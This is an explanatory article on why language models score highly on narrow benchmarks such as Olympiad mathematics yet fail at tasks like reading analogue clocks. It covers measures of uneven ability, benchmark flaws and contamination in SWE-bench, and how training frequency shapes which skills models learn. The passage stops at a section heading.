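# Why Language Models Do Well on Narrow Tasks but Fall Short of Coherent Everyday Competence

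## The gap between test scores and everyday competence

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write prose and software and answer questions, and recent versions also interpret pictures and operate other programs. Their abilities are uneven in ways people find hard to predict. A model may solve a competition problem that defeats most mathematics graduates and then fail at something a ten-year-old can do. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model's strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from those of people.

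A comparison between competition mathematics and clock reading has become the standard illustration of this gap. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students. The score earned gold, up from 28 points and silver in 2024, and the model worked in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), compares this result with ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%.

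The web edition from Stanford HAI and the body of the printed chapter both give the clock score as 50.6%, and the chapter attributes it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High in March 2026. The medal and the clock score therefore belong to different models from different companies, which makes the comparison slightly less direct. The contrast still holds, and it is greater for Claude Opus 4.6. That model led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between competing models' answers, in March 2026, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

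Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock designs and four questions about each. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must read the time or recognise that the clock shows an impossible one, add or subtract an interval, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another zone. The Decoder reported that Safar keeps the full set of clocks private so that the answers do not leak into training data. His human baseline came from only five people, who missed about one clock in ten, so some of the faces must be odd. The size of the mistakes is more telling than their number, because the median error was three minutes when people erred and ranged from about one to three hours when models did.

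Scores on Safar's test have risen quickly. The best model scored 13.3% when the test launched. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported that by September 2026 the leaderboard had GPT-5.6 Sol Max at 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. The test has grown since its launch, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the 50% figure is out of date.

### What a language model does

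A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. The digit grouping matters when models add long numbers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them mathematically. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a trained model completing "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" gets a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

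A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token from these probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. A model call consists of the request and its whole reply. Because of the randomness, two calls with the same question can end in different answers.

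Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. A model can do more computation before it answers by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that later passes can use. Many chatbots offer this as a "thinking" mode. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tested chatbots on the charts opticians use, reports that xAI's Grok identified the direction of 64.1% of the symbols in its fast mode and 96.6% in its thinking mode, while GPT's score fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. On an older copy of the ClockBench leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4% with thinking and 39.4% without it. Perhaps written steps are of little use to a model that has already misjudged the picture.

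Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, a separate program adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units, to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Human raters choose the better of several replies, and developers use these choices to adjust the weights further. For mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts thousands of problems, an automatic check marks each answer, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever led to correct answers.

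After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so information about a particular user or job must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. By itself, the model can only produce tokens. To let it search the web or run a program, developers wrap it in a harness, software that passes the model's requests to tools, puts the results back into the context window and calls the model again, often in a long loop. A test score for such a system reflects both the model and the harness.

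### Narrow tasks, integrated competence and three kinds of failure

A narrow task has a fixed form and a clear criterion of success. Solving an Olympiad problem, passing a coding test and reading a clock are all narrow tasks. The Stanford pairing therefore shows that models perform unevenly across narrow tasks, but it cannot by itself show that they lack everyday competence.

Integrated competence is the ability to choose, combine and correct one's skills without being told which ones a situation needs. The Indian Express reported in spring 2026 that when Anuradha Weeraman, a Sri Lankan engineer, asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away to have his car worked on, they told him to walk. The same article said that coding systems wrote code much faster than people but were not that good at seeing how each piece fitted into a larger application, and needed human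 help with it. Illingworth reports that Claude recommended he open a round-the-clock chat channel for his newsletter's subscribers and called it low maintenance, but never asked whether he had the hours to run it. These failures need not involve a lack of any skill that a test would measure.

People who discuss such failures often confuse three claims: that a model lacks a skill, that it has the skill but does not apply it, and that it applies the skill unreliably. Each claim needs different evidence.

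If a model lacks a skill, rewording the question or trying again will not produce it. Fu and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Stanford HAI summarises, gave models extra training on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on dials with distortions or thinner hands, so they had apparently learned only the styles they were trained on. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also judged their direction less accurately. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty comes more from combining several visual cues than from the training data. That may be right, but one round of extra training on synthetic images is weak evidence for it, and the later rise in ClockBench scores shows that the difficulty could at least be reduced.

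A model can have a skill but fail to use it when a prompt is worded differently. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* reports that Claude, accessed through its API, got 98.6% of the symbols right with the full prompt and 50.1% with a reduced one. The higher score shows that Claude could see which way the symbols pointed. The Yale Review describes a similar effect in word problems, which researchers at Apple reported in 2025. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The remark about size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. The sums were the same, so inability to add cannot explain the drop.

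A model's unreliability becomes visible only when it attempts the same task more than once. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests models on questions about scientific images, runs each of its 161 tasks three times and gives the model tools for running code and inspecting pictures. In November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 tasks (64%) correctly all three times. Artificial Analysis found that models which solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed a good deal in how consistently they did so. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. In three attempts, it will solve 99.2% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.2³) but only 51.2% all three times (0.8³). The higher figure is useful to someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but anyone who has to rely on the first reply is better off knowing how many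 tasks the model solves every time.

A screenshot of one silly answer is compatible with all three claims, which is why such screenshots, entertaining as they are, settle very little.

### The idea of jaggedness and the objection to it

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace this observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation while low-level perception needed a great deal. Machines could therefore be superhuman at some demanding tasks yet struggle with seemingly basic ones. Clock reading, which combines seeing with simple arithmetic, is close to what Moravec described.

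In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that the largest version of GPT-3 could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was still unreliable at simple arithmetic, which computers had long done well. Moravec's distinction between reasoning and perception does not explain this contrast, because both kinds of task involved only text.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers and found that the line between tasks it could and could not take over bore no relation to how hard people thought the tasks were. They called this line the "jagged technological frontier", a phrase VentureBeat credits to co-author Ethan Mollick. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularized the term "jagged intelligence". He wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that some things work extremely well by human standards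 while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He added that in people, knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

An obvious objection is that people are uneven too, since plenty of good mathematicians cannot cook. Morris and colleagues, who also propose an index of jaggedness, account for this in their definition by comparing a model with an aggregate of many people, including its strengths and weaknesses. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth, and a model that was somewhat worse than people at everything, by the same margin, would not be jagged either. Jaggedness in this sense is a relation between two profiles and doesn't imply that either is better.

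This answers the objection, but the result now depends on which people one picks. Average adults and trained experts give different baselines, and so do people with and without a calculator. The practical worry does not depend on that choice, however. Exams and job interviews work because one human skill is evidence of related ones. We can safely assume, for example, that an Olympiad medallist can read a clock. The Yale Review points out that the bar exam rests on assumptions of this sort, including that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A language model's high score on one task is much weaker evidence that it has related skills.

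### How far models had come by late 2026

These shortfalls can change as the technology develops. On OSWorld, which tests models on tasks on a real computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance, according to Stanford HAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from dozens of subjects, accuracy rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples, a preview version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% and the February 2026 version scored 84.6%, according to the same chapter.

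Progress on reading clocks has been slower, and even newer models may be unreliable on less common times. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad et al., 2026) describes a system that draws clocks showing a requested time. The researchers checked the drawings with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chosen for their ClockBench results, and with a small network that only reads clocks. For times on the quarter hour, the small network judged both hands to be in the right place in 77.7% of the pictures, GPT-5.6 in 71.8%, and Claude in 63.1%. For 48 other times, the small network's figure was almost unchanged at 77.6%, while GPT-5.6 fell to 50.7% and Claude to 46.7%. The most likely explanation is that the drawings were just as accurate but the language models had more trouble reading them. However, the study was designed to test the image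 generator, not the models checking its drawings, and its human annotators read only quarter-hour clocks.

Illingworth argues that the clock gap narrowed because a benchmark gave developers something to improve on. A clock face has a right answer, and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. But nobody records how draining a person's last two weeks were, so a model that plans someone's week has no comparable score to improve. The leaderboard is consistent with his explanation of the clock gap, but his only evidence for the claim about planning is one anecdote.

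## How uneven ability is measured

Measuring how uneven a model's abilities are requires a common scale for tasks as different as reading a clock and solving a competition problem. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare the model's score on each test with people's scores on the same test. They don't rely on raw percentages, because 75% may be a poor result on one test and an outstanding one on another.

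### The jaggedness index

For each task, their method subtracts the average human score μ from the model's score x and divides the difference by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average, which is better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. On tasks where computers outdo people by an enormous margin, a single z-score could swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

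J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J measures only this spread, not the model's overall level of ability or where its strengths lie. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at puzzles can have the same J as one with the opposite profile.

The worked example uses two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem contest for strong American school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1 is the older, easier version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved an average of 13.20 AIME problems. The human mean was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score was −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49 and J is 1.50. By these measures, Gemini 3 Pro was both better and more even, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, a mean of 1.38 and a J of 0.91.

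With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Two tasks are enough to show that a model can be well above people on one task and well below them on another. They can't show that Gemini became more even overall, because the gap between its scores on a different pair of tasks might have grown. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

Adding tasks would not automatically fix two other problems with the example. The first is that each test has a maximum score. A perfect AIME score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score to 1.57, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had about five times as much room to improve on the puzzles as on the mathematics. Any model that nears perfection on both will have a J close to 0.47, even if it can also solve much harder mathematics problems. The second problem is that the tests compare the model with different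 groups. The AIME baseline is contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline is people in general. Few ordinary adults could solve six AIME problems, so measured against them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its J would be about 2.0.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula. Morris and colleagues consider three kinds of list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the jobs people give to models. Lists of cognitive abilities are short, with ten to twenty headings, but researchers have not yet shown that a model's scores on them predict its usefulness. Lists of practical skills are closer to real work but impractically long (a European one has about 14,000 entries). The jobs people give to models change with the economy.

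### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most developed list of cognitive abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities based on about a century of test statistics and underlies most modern intelligence tests. The framework has ten abilities worth ten points each, so a system that solves all the tasks scores 100%.

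| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

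The total score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the profile did not become more even. With each ability scored as a percentage of its maximum, the standard deviation across the ten abilities was about 27 points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. This rough calculation differs from J because it does not divide by the spread among people. The result points the opposite way from the Gemini example, which is a reason not to generalise from either. GPT-5 gained six points in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage (the ability to retain new information from recent experience), largely because a model's weights stay fixed after training.

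Weighting the abilities equally is a choice. It makes speed count as much as reasoning, and someone who cares about office work could reasonably give hearing almost no weight. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score does not directly predict automation, since it leaves out specialised professional know-how. They specify tasks that anyone can test by hand instead of providing a fixed set of questions with automatic marking, which makes the framework harder to game and slower to update. In August 2026, their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a model from the summer of 2025, and there is no comparable figure for its successors.

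### How a zero disappears in an average

A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would get 90% in this framework, because the arithmetic mean lets a strength in any ability offset an equal weakness in any other. A reader who saw only the total might take the system for a nearly complete mind, even though it would forget a correction by the next day.

The score for a single ability can also combine uneven results on narrower skills. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, two thirds of the marks for its voice, and zeros for phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgment. Its 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

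Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means, in which a number p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. For n abilities with scores sᵢ:

M(p) = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. Its arithmetic mean is 50, its geometric mean 30 and its harmonic mean 18. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence score. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

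GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 whatever the value of p, because it scores at least as high on every ability. The exact figures are much less certain. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one millionth, and the result depends heavily on this arbitrary number. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with this floor but would be about 39% with a floor of 1%, and no memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%.

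Fourati also points out that the coherence scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests, such as the 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance. ARC-AGI-2 scores also rose above 80% within months, and that rise does not show whether models had learned to remember or to hear.

His more useful result concerns which improvements raise the score most. If GPT-5's memory storage alone rose from 0 to 30%, the ordinary average would go up by three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. Whether that jump reflects a real gain depends on the job. A model can draft a contract without being able to keep a rhythm, but one that forgets every correction would do poorly in almost any office job, so no single value of p suits both cases. Neither kind of mean measures how well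 a model combines its abilities, because the framework scores them separately. A system could therefore get full marks on all ten and still fail to identify which of them a situation needs.

### Why one number can fit many benchmarks

There is also serious evidence for a general ability across tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at coding too. Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in people in 1904, and it is the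 main statistical argument for general intelligence.

Epoch AI attaches substantial caveats to its correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common (the minimum is five). A wide range of release dates also raises the correlations. One data set runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

The agreement is nonetheless strong enough for Epoch AI to merge 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula behind it:

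expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The model should score 50% when C equals D, 88% when α(C − D) is 2, and 12% when it is −2. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the calculation can link an old test to a new one and place them all on one scale. Unlike the ten-ability profile, the index covers models from 2026. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

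Models can be jagged even if one number predicts much of their performance, because a correlation between benchmarks compares models with one another, while jaggedness compares models with people. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 20 and 30 on a clock test, where people average 30 and 90. The models rank in the same order on both tests, and their scores are perfectly correlated. Yet every model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at clocks. Adding 50 points to each clock score would close most of the gap with people on that test but leave the correlation unchanged.

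In Epoch's formula, a weakness that all models share raises D, the benchmark's difficulty, but doesn't lower C, the model's capability. The clock test therefore counts as a difficult benchmark, even though a child might find it easy. The index is a good tool for comparing models and following progress over time, but it can't reveal such a weakness.

A single number does not account for all the differences between models either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation. The first component, on which every benchmark counts positively, accounts for about half the variance. The second separates Anthropic's Claude models from others, chiefly OpenAI's. Models that score high on it do well at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision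 and advanced mathematics. This second component is only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

The cause of the common factor matters more for everyday competence than its exact size. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, which fits the early success of next-token prediction across many language tasks. In the "contingent" one, skills are separate, and scores rise together because wealthy developers work on all of them at once. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else, fits this world. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep one gives reason to expect improvement in skills that no developer is working on. Epoch AI takes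 the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Other analyses disagree even on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one in the same year. The results depend heavily on which models and tests researchers include, so although it seems safe to accept that there is a strong general factor, how to interpret it seems uncertain.

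### From a benchmark score to usefulness

All these measures take benchmark scores at face value. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's profile on benchmarks with the one users experience. A difference might mean that people are prompting the model badly, or that the benchmark does not resemble their work.

The economist Joshua Gans models the second possibility in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He pictures what an AI knows as pylons scattered along a river, with planks between them. The model's answers are reliable near a pylon and less reliable in the middle of a long span. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

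In the full version, the points of knowledge are placed at random and the right answer varies unpredictably between them. For a task at distances a and b from its two neighbouring points, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at either point and largest halfway between them. The gap containing a randomly chosen task is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the density of knowledge halves the expected error but leaves this ratio unchanged, so a better model can be more reliable everywhere and still be just as uneven relative to its average. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while headline scores rise.

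The paradox arises when the benchmark gives each gap equal weight but users' tasks are spread evenly along the river. Real users may ask mostly about common topics, where knowledge is dense, and then the benchmark would understate how well the model serves them. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) states more generally that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

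Suppose a model gets 95% of drafting tasks right and 60% of scheduling tasks. It will score 88% on a benchmark that is 80% drafting and 20% scheduling, but 67% at a firm with the opposite mix and 95% at a firm that only drafts. Gans proposes that developers publish scores by category, so that buyers can weight them by their own mix of tasks. His bridge analogy also suggests that unevenness does much less harm when people can tell in advance where the model is weak, since a user who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Learning where the weaknesses are by experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

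A good overall score can hide large differences between categories. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite an earlier analysis of a mathematics benchmark in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. Their own method identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts, and counts how often a benchmark's questions activate each one. Across ten benchmarks, run on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, a few concepts dominated and most had little coverage. The least covered concepts included keeping professional boundaries in role-play and referring back to a user's earlier messages, which matter a good deal in ordinary conversation. English football was among the best covered, an odd result that suggests some caution about the automatically generated concept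 labels.

Individual questions in a benchmark can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of what had been the standard programming test, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the fault without breaking anything else. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test.

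OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the sample. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution could lack. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample consisted of problems that models tended to fail. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could reach by solving the problems as described.

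These flaws made models look worse than they were, while exposure to the problems during training made them look better. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini could recite a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a required parameter that the description left out, and dated it to a later release of the software. OpenAI did not estimate how many points such recall added, so we cannot tell from the audit what the true scores would have been. But the last few points of progress on this test were poor evidence of better programming.

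OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited the new benchmark for the same kinds of flaw.

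## How training decides which skills become strong

Programming scores have risen this fast partly because programming suits both stages of a model's training. The model can imitate the enormous amount of code on the public web during pre-training, and a computer can check whether a new program works, so reinforcement learning can reward the programs that do. Most everyday skills, such as deciding what to do first on a busy morning, have neither advantage.

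### What imitating text makes easy

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed studying language models as biologists study animals, by asking what problem shaped them. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. For language models in pre-training, the problem is predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when a task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where likelihood should make no difference.

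In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. Shifts of 12 and 13 provide a clean test because the procedure is the same, but 13 is more than 100 times as common online. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is good English but a different message.

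The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Similarly, in arithmetic, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

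### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Outsiders do not know exactly what text GPT-4 learned from, so researchers running experiments like these have to estimate what was common in it. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data he made himself.

The model learned only the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved board. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, and each later one names the tile that moves. A conventional program, which he calls the teacher, solved a million random boards. The model, which is the same type of network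 as the one behind ChatGPT, was not given the rules and learned to predict the next token in these solutions.

Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards it had not seen before. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two others by a different route, and failed on the remaining two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

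Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the only right answer was the full stop. The model assigned over 97% probability to its first wrong moves, so its probabilities did not indicate that they were mistakes.

The cause is that Bhatia chose the training boards at random, and a random board is almost always thoroughly scrambled. Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so a million training boards would probably contain none. Every one of the teacher's solutions does pass through a nearly finished board, so the model had predicted a final move a million times, but never straight after the description of a starting board.

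People learn the puzzle in the opposite order, starting with easy boards. The experiment cannot show that chatbots fail for the same reason, since their training data are far more varied, and training this model on a few thousand easy boards would probably have fixed the problem. But it does show that a model can be nearly perfect on typical cases and still fail on cases that any person would call simpler, because what makes a case easy for a model that learns by imitation is its resemblance to the training data.

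### Why common tasks crowd out rare ones

Even a rare task turns up many times in trillions of words, so one might expect a model to learn it eventually. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why this can fail to happen. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some much more frequent than others. To solve a task, a network has to represent certain features of its input. In this setting, they prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N features with the greatest utility:

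utility = π × λ

Here π is the task's share of the training data and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving the task. Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and in both the first feature contributes 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01. The ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and only its tenth falls below 0.01. A network with room for nine features will therefore use all of them for the common task and leave out even the most basic feature of the rare one.

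The order in which examples arrive makes rare skills even harder to learn. As long as a network can still improve on common tasks, each batch of common examples changes its weights strongly. A small network learns something from a rare example, but the next common batches overwrite it. A larger network soon has little left to learn about the common tasks, so common batches change its weights only slightly, and what it learned from the rare example survives until the next one. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by withholding the rare task for long stretches and then supplying its examples all at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost most of the skill during the gaps, while wide ones kept it.

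They then tested real language models from the open OLMo family, with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that they mixed two invented tasks into ordinary training text, one comparing numbers and the other a form of addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The tasks appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 examples in each batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex versions. Leading models are much larger than 4 billion weights, so the tasks they miss are presumably much rarer, but the argument gives no reason to think the threshold disappears. Adding more examples of the task to the data may be a cheaper remedy than training a larger model.

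### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier experiments on it. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare version, o1 scored about the same on both versions, whereas five older models had shown large differences.

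Part of the reason was that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were less likely sentences, it again decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens on rare tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

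Later models can count letters more accurately when they reason in writing first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which were right in 80.3% of calls without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 was wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test is weak evidence about the effect of frequency itself, because it had only five items and letter counting is difficult mainly because tokens hide the spelling of words.

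Sometimes the model can carry out a rare procedure but needs a push to do so. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that generates explicit instructions for a task, and on shift ciphers these helped most with the uncommon shifts. A possible explanation is that the instructions spell out what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. (The benefit was not universal: GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10.)

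Familiarity with a subject can also keep a model from using information in its prompt. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models had to infer structural features of 127 languages from sentences paired with English translations. Google's Gemma 4 could name 64% of the languages, and the content of the sentence pairs made no clear difference to its answers. The researchers then put the languages into a cipher, and Gemma could no longer name any of them. Its score was now 2.8 points higher with 128 pairs than with 16, and mismatching the sentences and translations lowered its score by up to 5.3 points. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model could learn something from the examples but did not do so when it could rely on recall.

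### How automatic marking strengthens a skill

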